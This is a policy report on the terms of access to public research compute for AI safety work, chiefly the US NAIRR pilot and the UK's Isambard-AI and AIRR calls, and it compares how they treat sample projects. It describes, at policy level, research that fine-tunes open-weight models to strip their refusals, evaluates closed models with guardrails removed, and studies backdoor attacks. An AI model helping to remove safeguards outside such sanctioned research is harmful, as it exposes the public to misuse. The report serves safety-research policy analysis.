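# Terms of access to public research compute for AI safety work

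## What public research compute is and what its terms decide

Public research compute is computing time, cloud credits or access to AI models that a government provides or brokers for researchers at no charge. In the United States, the National Science Foundation leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. The United Kingdom has the AI Research Resource, built around supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge. Researchers apply with a project, and successful applicants receive an allocation, which is a grant of computing time or credits to one project for a fixed period. Programmes often measure computing time in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is an hour on one graphics processing unit, the chip used to train and run most AI models.

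Every allocation comes with terms of access, which set who may apply, what they may do, which models they may use and what they must publish. These terms matter a good deal for AI safety research. This research includes alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend), interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it produces its outputs), the study of safeguards and dangerous capabilities, and evaluating models for any of these. Some of this work involves deliberately doing things a cautious provider would not want anyone to do, such as removing a model's refusals to test how easily they can be removed.

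### Why researchers borrow computing power

Most academics have little hardware of their own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% reported no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences and found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper, although only about one paper in six gave a number. Non-profit research groups often lack even a campus cluster and must rent or borrow hardware.

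Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States, with 1,144 GPUs, and its standard policy limits each user to 16 at once, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million). OpenAI used roughly half of that capacity for research and training, and the rest to serve users. If each of Harvard's chips counts as one H100, OpenAI's capacity for research and training was about 760 times the size of the Harvard cluster.

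A safety researcher can do more with four GPUs than people often assume. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) calculated from their benchmarks that four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, from scratch in 18 days. The tighter limit is the size of model a researcher can load. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes, while four of Nvidia's H200 chips hold 564 gigabytes. Compression can make such a model fit, but the researcher is then studying a slightly different model. So a researcher with four GPUs can study small models closely but has trouble with the large ones, whose capabilities cause most of the concern. Some systems are out of reach whatever the hardware, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public (*International AI Safety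 Report 2026*, 2026).

### The four kinds of terms

ACCESS, the American programme that allots time on shared academic supercomputers, requires project leaders in most cases to be US-based researchers or educators at graduate-student level or higher. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page, the NAIRR pilot's call admits US-based researchers from universities, non-profits, government bodies and startups. A safety researcher in Toronto could not lead a project under either programme. Eligibility rules are also a poor guide to who gets computing time. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023 the most research-intensive American universities supplied about 71% of users on the shared national systems and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

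Permitted use depends on both the subject of the research and the provider's usage policy, which sets out what its machines or models may be used for. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page lists AI safety, reliability, security and privacy among the pilot's focus areas. But an award for safety research does not by itself lift a provider's rule against, say, generating malicious code, which an evaluation of hacking ability may require.

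The terms also determine which models a researcher can use. Some allocations provide bare machines on which users can install whatever they like, while others provide credit for a company's service, where the company chooses what to offer.

The last terms cover results. The NAIRR pilot requires that "all project results must be open and publishable", and Columbia University adds that teams should make all project products public "to the extent possible", send in brief updates and file a three-page final report. The pilot also posts each project leader's name and an abstract on its website, according to NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. Researchers in most fields would publish anyway, but the requirement is awkward for a team whose product is a model with its safeguards removed. The wording does not make clear how much such a team could withhold under "to the extent possible".

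### Lending a machine and lending a model

A government can lend a researcher a machine or access to a model, and the difference determines whose rules apply. On a borrowed machine, the researcher can install an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The model's developer then has almost no control over how it is used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can easily switch off filters outside the model, that they can retrain the model to remove the safeguards inside it, and that nobody can monitor all the copies centrally. A licence may still formally bind the user, but in practice the rules that matter are those of the machine's owner.

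Outsiders can use closed models only through the developer's service, usually an application programming interface (API) that takes in requests and returns answers. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut people off. It can also run a safeguard classifier, a second AI system that detects restricted requests and blocks or reroutes them. If a government pays for a researcher's credits on such a service, the developer's rules still apply unless someone negotiates an exception.

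This matters more because open-weight models are close behind the frontier, so work on them is relevant to the systems that people worry about most. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at four months since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. Researchers can therefore use borrowed machines to study models near the frontier, but not to answer questions about a particular closed model, such as whether its own safeguards hold.

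Researchers classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs, which the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls typical of most current third-party evaluations. With white-box access they can also inspect or change the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, and the activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while working on an input. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place grey-box access in between, where evaluators see some internal quantities, such as the probabilities behind each output word. Under structured access, developers give chosen users some of these abilities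 but keep the weights to themselves. Safeguards can be on or off at any level of access, so an evaluator can have black-box access to a version of a model that never refuses, or white-box access to one that refuses constantly.

### Three sample projects

The effects of access terms are easiest to see in specific projects. The three below are composites, with sizes taken or estimated from recent studies.

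| Project | Computing | Access to the model | Freedom over results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reading the internals of an open-weight model | About 1,000 GPU hours for a small model, more with failed runs | White-box, no special permission | Can publish everything |
| B: fine-tuning an open-weight model to test whether its safeguards survive | About 400 GPU hours per small model, several thousand for a broad comparison | White-box, on a machine whose owner allows the removal of safeguards | Publishes findings, may need to withhold altered weights |
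| C: evaluating a closed model with its safeguards off | Almost no GPU hours, but about $3,000 in usage charges per benchmark | Black-box, to a version without refusals or classifiers | Publishes conclusions without a developer's veto, may need to withhold dangerous details |

The figure for project A comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), an interpretability study that worked largely on Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. The researchers trained transcoders, small networks that break one part of a model's computation into pieces a person can try to interpret. The itemised training and evaluation runs add up to between 900 and 1,020 hours on H200 chips. Such projects tend to use more compute than their papers report. Hao and colleagues asked authors directly, and 46% of those they could check had used more GPUs than their papers indicated,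 partly because some experiments went unpublished. Even so, the smallest British awards, of up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months according to the OECD's database entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), would cover project A several times over. The transcoder study also made 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude, Anthropic's closed model, to grade results, so a project about an open model can still need credit for a closed one as a tool.

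Project B follows *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. At an assumed one GPU hour per trial, the 360 trials for a small model take 360 GPU hours, and the whole set takes about 7,600. Every model tested was vulnerable to at least one attack that left most of its general ability intact. This is useful to know for anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights, but a usage policy written with ordinary misuse in mind might prohibit such testing. Project B's publication needs are modest, since Hossain and colleagues released their toolkit openly and the field does not treat the methods as secret. The team does need the right to decide case by case what to publish, because anyone could use a capable model with its refusals removed, without further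 work.

Project C needs hardly any public machine time. Running ten closed models through *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents that operate computers, cost $11,737 in API charges, and the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone was $3,003. A small grant could pay for that. It is harder to get a model without the guardrails of a commercial service. Charnock and colleagues point out that those guardrails can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI gave METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, API access to a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published evaluation. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat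 the evaluation as robust formal oversight. To support project C, a government programme would have to obtain both the model and better publication terms from a company that has no obligation to provide either.

### Two claims to test

Supporters of public research compute can claim that it makes independent safety research possible. The number of users is weak evidence for this. According to Allen and Taufer, the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, but that total does not show how many studied safety or what they would have done without the help. Project A's thousand GPU-hours would take about ten days on four H200s, so a well-equipped academic could run it without public compute. Stronger evidence would be safety studies that needed more compute than their teams could otherwise get, particularly for work on large models, and that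 produced results other people used. Evidence against the claim would be terms that shut out projects B and C, or safety researchers who looked at the conditions and rented hardware instead, though programme records would include few of these researchers.

The opposing claim is that these programmes spread dangerous capabilities. Testing it requires measuring proliferation risk, the added chance that dangerous models, methods or capabilities reach people who would misuse them, against a baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes research that does this for model releases. Researchers deliberately adapt an open-weight model for biological or cyber misuse, then compare it with existing open and closed models. For a computing programme, the baseline is what an applicant could do with rented chips and a downloaded model. The added risk therefore depends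 partly on how much computing dangerous work takes, and partly on whether the programme scrutinises applicants more closely than a cloud company does.

Results could also cause harm if projects had to publish an altered model or a working attack, which people who never applied for computing time could then use. The relevant evidence is whether funded projects released anything beyond what was already free to download. Recorded misuse of public machines would strongly support the claim. A lack of records is weaker evidence against it where operators do not check what their users run.

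## The United States: the National AI Research Resource

### What the Task Force recommended

In 2020 Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office to set up a task force on a shared AI research service. Its twelve members came equally from government, universities and private organisations. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a service costing $2.6 billion over six years, with at least one machine able to train a model of a trillion parameters. The service's main aim was to bring in researchers and students who had no access to such equipment. The plan names AI safety, along with auditing, testing and evaluation, among the fields that could benefit.

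The Task Force wanted the main users to be people based in the United States and affiliated with a university, a non-profit, a public body, or a small company that already held a federal research grant. Other private-sector researchers would get limited access for work in the public interest. Staff would decide requests worth about $1,000 within two weeks, and panels of outside experts would judge larger ones every quarter. Because scrutiny would rise with the size of a request, a small project on a dangerous subject would face a lighter review than a large one on crop yields, unless the ethics rules required more scrutiny.

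Those ethics rules called for an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people, which would advise on bias, fairness and "AI risks and blind spots", examine how researchers used the resources they received, and handle complaints. The service's operator would work with the board on published criteria for judging proposals, and every user would complete training before getting access and renew it each year. Both the criteria and the training concerned privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. They would apply to a project that collected photographs of people without consent, but it is much less clear that they would apply to one that removes a language model's refusals, since that does not directly affect anyone's privacy or civil rights.

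The security plan also concentrated on data. The Task Force recommended the Five Safes, a framework that custodians of confidential data use to vet projects, people and outputs. It also divided the service into two zones: NAIRR-Open, which would follow the relaxed security practices of academic computing, and NAIRR-Secure, which would consist of closed environments for material such as health records. The Task Force did not propose a zone for models that are themselves hazardous.

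### A pilot built from borrowed parts

As late as June 2025, Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded the resource, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). NSF instead started a pilot in January 2024, which was an option in the Task Force's plan and which an executive order from President Biden required. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reported 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners at the launch. The agencies contributed time on existing supercomputers, and the companies donated cloud credits, software and access to models.

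Because of this origin, each provider in the pilot keeps its own rules, although NSF coordinates the applications. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, eligibility, privacy and security arrangements can differ between resources.

Asked at the launch how the agency would vet datasets, an NSF official told reporters that it would set up an external ethics advisory committee. Two years later, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) described six steps in the allocation process, from submission to progress reports, and none is an ethics review. A committee may still advise on datasets, but it has no visible role in deciding which projects go ahead.

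### How the calls changed

NSF and its partners have described the pilot's priorities in three ways since 2024.

| Call | Place of safety research | Time allowed for a project |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | The theme of the whole call: "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" | 6 months |
| May 2024 | One of five domain areas: "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" | 12 months |
| January 2026 | Half of one of six focus areas: "AI interpretability, security and trust" | 12 months |

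The first call was close to a safety programme. The NAIRR Pilot listed five research aims, which in summary were:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems;
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias;
- making models more interpretable and private;
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, meaning inputs or tampering designed to make them fail;
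- assuring that models align with societal values and obey safety guarantees.

Each of the three sample projects would have fitted one of the aims. Reading a model's internals (project A) falls under the third aim, attacking an open-weight model's safeguards (project B) under the fourth, and evaluating a closed model (project C) under the first. Research on health, the environment and education could get compute time only as a secondary consideration.

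The May 2024 call reversed much of this. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's copy of the call lists eight cross-cutting areas, mostly about using AI for science, followed by five domain areas. Safety is the first of the five, ahead of medicine, agriculture and infrastructure, manufacturing, and the environment. By January 2026 the focus areas no longer included the word "safety". The first of the six areas combined AI methods for scientific discovery with work on interpretability, security and trust.

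Politics explains part of the change. The first call took its theme from the title of Biden's executive order, while NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. But the biggest demotion of safety came under Biden, in May 2024, when the pilot widened from a safety call to a general one.

The wording matters because reviewers score each proposal on how well it matches the focus areas. Most safety researchers can adapt. Interpretability is still listed, project B's team can describe its work as security research, and Dahan and colleagues give "Benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work. Alignment research has lost the most, since nothing in the current list replaces the aim about societal values and safety guarantees. A team studying whether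 models deceive their users, for example, would have to argue that this is a matter of trust, or hope to be accepted as one of the other projects that the pilot "may secondarily" consider.

### Applying for an allocation

The project leader and every other user must work through an eligible organisation physically located in the United States, so a co-author in Toronto could not log in to the machine. Startups and small businesses need an existing federal grant. Applicants must also write from an institutional email address, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's page rules out Gmail. A small non-profit with its own domain can meet that condition, but an independent researcher living on a personal grant probably cannot. The pilot provides no salaries or other research funding and expects applicants to have money for the work already.

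The proposal runs to three pages, with references in a separate document. It covers the scientific goal, the computing needed, the support needed and the team. Reviewers judge it on six points:

- fit with the focus areas;
- readiness to start;
- feasibility;
- need for the pilot's resources;
- the team's experience;
- the estimate of computing required.

None of the six covers what could go wrong if the work succeeds. The closest is a request to declare legal restrictions, such as export-controlled code or protected health information. Project B's team could complete the whole form truthfully without discussing the risk of producing a capable model that refuses nothing. This makes the pilot easy for safety researchers to enter, but it leaves reviewers no set point at which to consider misuse.

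Requests have no fixed upper limit. At least two reviewers read each proposal. The most common faults Dahan and colleagues describe are practical, such as not showing the arithmetic behind a request or writing it like a grant application.

Applicants must list their team members' citizenship if they want to use restricted federal facilities. Citizenship otherwise matters only for a few resources. A laboratory with many foreign doctoral students can request a university machine instead.

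Decisions have become slower. In May 2024 the pilot promised an answer by the end of the month to anyone who applied by the 15th. It soon changed this in its FAQ to the end of the following month, and by January 2026 the process could take three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts. Project A can wait that long because its open-weight model will still be available, but by the time Project C gets access, the developer may have replaced the model it wanted to test. A newer start-up option gives an answer within two weeks, but it covers a single resource for up to three months and is meant mainly for trial runs.

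### Open results

In its first call, the pilot required results to be open and publishable, explaining that it wanted "open, pre-competitive results" that could shape the future service. Applicants had to say where and when they would publish. By January 2026 the requirement was shorter and, if anything, stronger: "Research products must be made openly available."

The first call made allowance for commercial secrets by letting project leaders who expected to produce valuable intellectual property approach the providers able to accommodate it. The Task Force had also suggested exceptions to its open-source rule for small businesses and protected data. There is no similar provision for results that would be dangerous to release. A team with such results can rely only on the vague phrase "to the extent possible" in Columbia University's account of the rules, or hope that NSF interprets the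 rules sympathetically.

Project B's team could address this in advance by stating in the proposal's required publication plan that it will release its measurements and methods but keep the altered weights. If reviewers approved the plan, the team could cite that approval later. This would be an informal solution, and adding one sentence to the rules could close the gap.

The reporting duties are light. Project leaders must submit a first update after one month, a second after three (six under the later rules), and a final report. They write these progress reports themselves. The pilot's general rules do not require anyone to check what a team ran, so whether anyone does depends on the machine's operator.

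### The matching committee

After reviewers approve a proposal, a matching committee decides which resource the project will use. According to Dahan and colleagues, this committee "includes reps from every resource-provider". It may reduce the amount requested or move the project to a different machine.

This arrangement is sensible for most researchers, since the people who run the machines know which projects suit them. It is awkward for a team that wants to test a donor's product. OpenAI and Anthropic are both providers in the pilot, so a proposal to look for weaknesses in either company's models would normally reach that company's representatives before the work began. The company would learn which weaknesses the team meant to look for and could fix them first, or watch the team's account. It would also have a say in whether the team received its credits. The process Dahan and colleagues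 describe has no rule requiring a company's representative to recuse themselves in such a case.

None of this is evidence that a company has ever blocked or weakened a critical project. Peer review comes first, so a donor cannot easily lower a proposal's scientific score. But researchers may well propose less pointed questions, and there would be no record of the studies they decided not to propose.

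Applicants can avoid this by asking to be "invisible to non-gov partners" if they request only government-funded resources. This restriction only modestly limits work on open-weight models. Dahan and colleagues list about 1,360 of Nvidia's H100 or comparable Grace Hopper chips on federally supported machines, along with many older ones. Applicants lose access to the donated resources, including Microsoft's cloud, specialised hardware from companies such as Cerebras, and all credits for closed models.

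The opt-out therefore protects project B well but barely helps project C, which needs little besides a company's model. Project C's team could opt out and pay the usage charges from its own grant, but it would then have hardly any reason to apply. Opting out also hides a project only temporarily, since a company can read the published abstract once the project has started.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic contributions

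Some donors restricted what their gifts could support. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on "AI safety, evaluations, and societal impacts", and a further $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change, so its gift was not available for safety research.

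A million dollars would pay for about 330 runs of one agent benchmark on GPT-6 Astra, at the $3,003 per run estimated earlier. The published offer does not mention a version without safeguards. The credits buy "model access", which appears to mean the ordinary commercial service.

It is uncertain how much of either contribution remains. Dahan and colleagues listed both companies as providers in January 2026, when the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were apparently on pause. NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*, from spring 2026, lists both as current partners, and NSF's programme page still described the two original offers in July. But NSF presents them as commitments the partners made during the pilot phase and gives no balance. Researchers may have used up the credits long ago, or the companies may have renewed them on different terms, so an applicant would have to ask what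 is available.

### How many awards go to safety research

NSF puts the pilot's total at more than 800 research projects by September 2026 but does not say how many concern safety. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) gives the best description of an early cohort, which won computing time under the call that prioritized safety. The department mentions work on the safety and security of language models and several projects on privacy, but also permafrost mapping, aquatic science and the identification of farm pests. Even the safety call therefore supported a fair amount of ordinary applied science.

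A rough count is possible from projects that the pilot and its participants have publicised. It covers 25 of them:

- twelve featured projects and one news item on the pilot's home page in spring 2026;
- three featured projects from March 2026, in a copy of the home page kept by Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*;
- five projects in a partnership with IBM, from the AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program*;
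- four first-round projects announced by Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024), by NYU Tandon and by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*.

A project counts as safety research if its title or short description concerns alignment, interpretability, safeguards, dangerous capabilities, or evaluating models for these. Three of the 25 projects qualify. One studies backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Another studies security flaws in models that write code, and the third is about interpreting models that handle both text and images. Including work on privacy and data protection brings the total to six. None of the twelve projects featured in spring 2026 qualifies under either definition. Their topics include water modelling, cancer treatment, farm robots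 and nuclear energy.

This count covers only projects that people chose to publicise and relies on very short descriptions, so it cannot give the share among all 800. Finding that share would require classifying every abstract on the pilot's awards page. *Trust Issues*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, used a random sample of NSF computing grants from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that 10 to 15% of AI funding supported trustworthy AI, including privacy and fairness. Six of the pilot's 25 publicised projects meet a similar definition, which is a somewhat higher share, but the sample is too small and selective for the difference to mean much.

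The count shows that adversarial research can be approved. Reviewers accepted work on backdoors, which usually involves deliberately building corrupted models. None of the 25 projects plainly involves removing a model's safeguards or testing a closed model without them.

Hubble, one of the borderline cases, is also the best available evidence that the pilot makes research possible. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute built this open-source tool for studying how language models memorise and repeat their training data, including personal information. The pilot's staff say its resources made the project possible. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because experiments on memorisation often require training models from scratch, which takes far more computing than examining the internals of a finished model.

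### The permanent operations centre

NSF announced a permanent operations centre in September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted $55 million to $65 million a year for the equivalent body. The centre will run a single national portal, support users, coordinate the providers and gradually take over the pilot's work.

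The announcement contains no new terms of access. NSF's 2025 solicitation, which invited bids to run the centre, leaves most of them to be decided later. The winner must establish "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" while emphasising openness and transparency, but NSF's description of the programme does not define "appropriate". The centre has 12 months to submit a plan for handling allocations and 24 months to complete the transition. If both periods began with the announcement, the plan is due around September 2027 and the transition could last until September 2028. The pilot's rules presumably apply in the meantime.

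NSF also scaled down the Task Force's advisory structure. Its programme description provides for a User Forum with an elected chair and board, leaves open whether NSF will form its own advisory board, and omits the Task Force's Ethics Advisory Board. One of the centre's four goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust", but NSF's suggested measures of success include patents, startups, student numbers and conference papers, none of which would show progress on that goal. The centre's deputy director told Bruch that the centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Safety researchers will probably be a minority of the centre's users, as they seem to be now.

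NAIRR Secure continues as a separate branch under the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. It offers closed environments for research on sensitive data, much of it medical. Similar environments could hold a model with its safeguards removed, so that approved researchers could work on it with checks on what leaves. However, NSF's current description covers only data, and the agencies would have to decide to extend it to models.

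Of the sample projects, A does best under the current terms. Interpretability is a named priority, the team can publish everything, and the thousand GPU hours it needs are less than the federally supported H100-class chips together supply in one hour. The only complication is that the project uses a closed model to grade results. If the team requests donated credits to pay for that model, companies will see the proposal, but this matters little for a study of an open-weight model.

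Project B can probably get access, since its team can describe it as security research and keep the proposal away from companies. The difficulties come later. The operator of its machine may forbid removing safeguards, and the open-results rule has no exception for weights that should stay private. Both problems can be solved within the current structure. The centre will be writing security requirements anyway, and it could add a clause that permits tampering research and lets teams withhold hazardous outputs.

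The pilot offers Project C very little. It may be able to supply credits, but its published terms don't provide a model without refusals or classifiers, and the developer would see the proposal. Even if the developer were generous, the team would have a legal problem, because it could not accept the terms OpenAI set for METR and also promise the pilot that all its results would be open. The solicitation gives the centre no money to select or fund new resources, so negotiating better terms would fall largely to NSF.

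## The United Kingdom: Isambard-AI and the Alignment Project

In Britain, two bodies do what the American pilot attempts in one programme. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, awards time on the supercomputers of the AI Research Resource. The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, gives grants for safety research, and its largest fund, the Alignment Project, has offered cloud credits as well as money. UKRI selects mostly by scientific field and accepts only projects carried out in Britain, whereas the Alignment Project chose projects for their safety purpose and took applications from anywhere.

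### The contract for using Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and is the most powerful public computer in the UK. Anyone who uses it enters a contract on their employer's behalf under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. The contract allows use only for the project the user described beforehand, which must be a UKRI grant award unless the university agrees otherwise in writing. A team that was awarded time for interpretability work and then used it to remove a model's refusals would be in breach, so project B's team should describe its attacks from the start.

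The terms ban commercial use, sending malicious software, and use for "illegal or immoral purposes", examples of which include money-laundering, pornography, violence and "offensive, obscene, abusive, menacing" behaviour. These are ordinary rules against misuse, but they are awkward for safety research. Project B measures an attack by how often the altered model complies with harmful requests, so it will generate a lot of offensive text on the university's machine. Because the ban is on purposes, the team can reasonably argue that its purpose is testing, though a cautious employer would want that reading confirmed in writing.

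The contract does not mention dangerous capabilities, the removal of safeguards, or model evaluations. Users must obey the law and any government guidance on AI, including the EU's AI Act where it applies. They must also follow five acceptable-use, network and security policies, which may add restrictions. The contract itself neither forbids nor protects project B, and it does not make anyone at the university responsible for deciding whether a hazardous experiment should go ahead.

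One clause requires Isambard-AI users to "disseminate the useful results" of their research to the public. Another, on subsidy control, requires them to make "all results" freely available. The second clause cites the conditions of the grant that paid for the machine, but the excerpts of those conditions that the university publishes as *Schedule 1* mention only useful results. Project B's team could therefore argue that its measurements are the useful results and the altered weights are a by-product it need not release. That argument would be weaker under the American pilot's open-results rule.

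Almost all the security duties fall on the user, who is "wholly responsible" for complying with British and American export controls, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 and UKRI's principles on safe collaboration. This responsibility covers the project's outputs and everyone who gets access through the team. The university doesn't offer to tell a team whether an altered model counts as controlled technology, so a three-person lab would have to work that out itself or pay a lawyer.

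The terms also limit data exchange to locations that users listed in a due diligence assessment and that the university or UKRI approved. This could apply even to project A, whose team relies on Anthropic's servers for grading. On a literal reading, the team would need approval for that location first.

The university has broad powers to enforce these terms. It can ask about anything a team stores or produces on the machine to check compliance, and it may share project details with UKRI or the government. It can suspend a team that seems to be breaking the terms and halt a running program to protect the system or other users. It can also close accounts if a team's work poses a security risk "to the System or any third party". That phrase is the closest the contract comes to a rule on hazardous models. The university could plausibly invoke it against a team about to publish a capable model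 that refuses nothing, but researchers can't tell from the clause in advance which work it covers.

Finally, the user's institution must cover Bristol's costs if a third party makes a claim over the project. The contract sets no limit on this indemnity, but caps Bristol's own liability at £1,000 in most cases. If someone committed a crime with a model that project B had released, and the victim sued Bristol, the team's employer would pay. Such a claim is unlikely, and a large university would probably treat the clause as boilerplate, but a non-profit with six staff might not. The indemnity is the only part of the contract that gives teams a financial reason to keep dangerous outputs private.

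### What the machine was for, and what the calls ask for

The grant for Isambard-AI came with a short annex of Access Principles. Its list of the machine's purposes begins with "AI safety research", ahead of computing for universities, non-profits and public bodies. The annex dates from when the government's safety unit was called the Frontier Model Taskforce, before it became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. The list shows that safety was part of the case for buying the machine, but its order may mean little, since the annex reserves no share of the machine for safety.

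The same grant has an ethics clause, which states that running AI supercomputers raises "a number of ethical and legal challenges". It makes UKRI and the university jointly responsible for identifying ethical issues in "the Project" and taking them to the relevant approval body. However, the grant defines the Project as buying the machine, operating it and managing access, and expressly excludes users' research. The clause therefore does not cover users' experiments, which would be the source of any hazardous model.

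The government may have meant to support safety research mainly through its own institute. A slide from *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) lists the AI Safety Institute as a source of demand on the machine, alongside the national allocation schemes and the university's own share. Independent researchers have to apply through the public calls, which have had other priorities. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) was open for a week and covered fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. In a later call for medium-sized projects, UKRI particularly wanted work on five government missions, including economic growth and clean energy.

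The biggest awards came with the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. It offered up to 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year of continuous running. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, for use over 6 or 12 months, in six priority areas:

- AI for scientific discovery;
- engineering biology;
- fusion energy;
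- materials science;
- medical research;
- quantum technology.

A safety team's best chance was the first area, which included new algorithms and software tools. Reviewers scored fit with the priority areas, so a project they considered a poor match would still have lost marks. The minimum request was a harder barrier, at more than six times what all of project B needs and about 50 times what project A needs. Only unusually large safety studies would qualify, such as one that trains many models from scratch to see when an unwanted behaviour appears.

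Applicants reviewed up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline forfeited their own application. UKRI used separate pools of reviewers so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. It then sorted proposals into three tiers and allotted time to the top tier first, then the middle tier, partly by lottery. UKRI and its sponsoring department made the final decisions.

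Unlike the American pilot's matching committee, this system gives donor companies no seat. A company could still see a safety proposal, but only if one of its staff had applied and happened to be assigned it for review. The drawback is that the reviewers are people who applied under the six priority areas, so an alignment proposal would go mostly to specialists in subjects like fusion and medicine, who may not know how to judge it. If they scored it below the quality threshold, it could not enter the lottery.

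The call also scored applicants on ethical considerations and how they would manage them, a criterion the American pilot lacks. A reviewer could use it to ask what would happen to a model after a team had removed its safeguards. But the safety projects for which that question matters most were largely too small or too far off-topic to apply.

Winners also had to accept that the government might pause their access, with as much notice as possible, to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". Neither term has a published definition. A pause would be a nuisance for most research, but a more serious problem for a team trying to quickly test a newly released model.

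### Smaller awards and company routes

Safety researchers are more likely to use the Gateway route, which has no closing date.

| Route | Largest award | Who can apply | Closest match to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours over 3 months | UK universities, non-profits, public bodies and firms | Resistance to attacks and explainable decisions, as example topics |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU hours over 3 months | Small and medium-sized UK firms | None named; supports products before launch |
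| AI open access (2026) | 1.4 million GPU hours over 6 or 12 months | UK universities, non-profits, public bodies and firms | None named |
| Sovereign AI | 1 million GPU hours | UK startups | "Trust & assurance", one of six focus areas |

According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of staff gives each Gateway application a light-touch review. UKRI awards time every fortnight, using a partial lottery and giving priority to newcomers. Successful applicants should have access about a month after applying and can later request a 50% top-up. Applicants may choose Isambard-AI or Zenith, a new machine at Cambridge. The example topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and can explain their decisions, which is close to the subject of projects A and B.

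In November 2025, UKRI asked Gateway reviewers whether a project was in scope, whether the computing time would add value, and whether anyone had raised concerns about the project's compliance information. By October 2026, the published criteria no longer mentioned compliance concerns, and reviewers had to consider whether the project supported the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities. Applicants still submit compliance information, but assessors do not score it. A safety team can meet the new criterion fairly easily, since the government runs its own institute on AI safety. But the change removed the only listed criterion under which a reviewer might have raised the risk of misuse.

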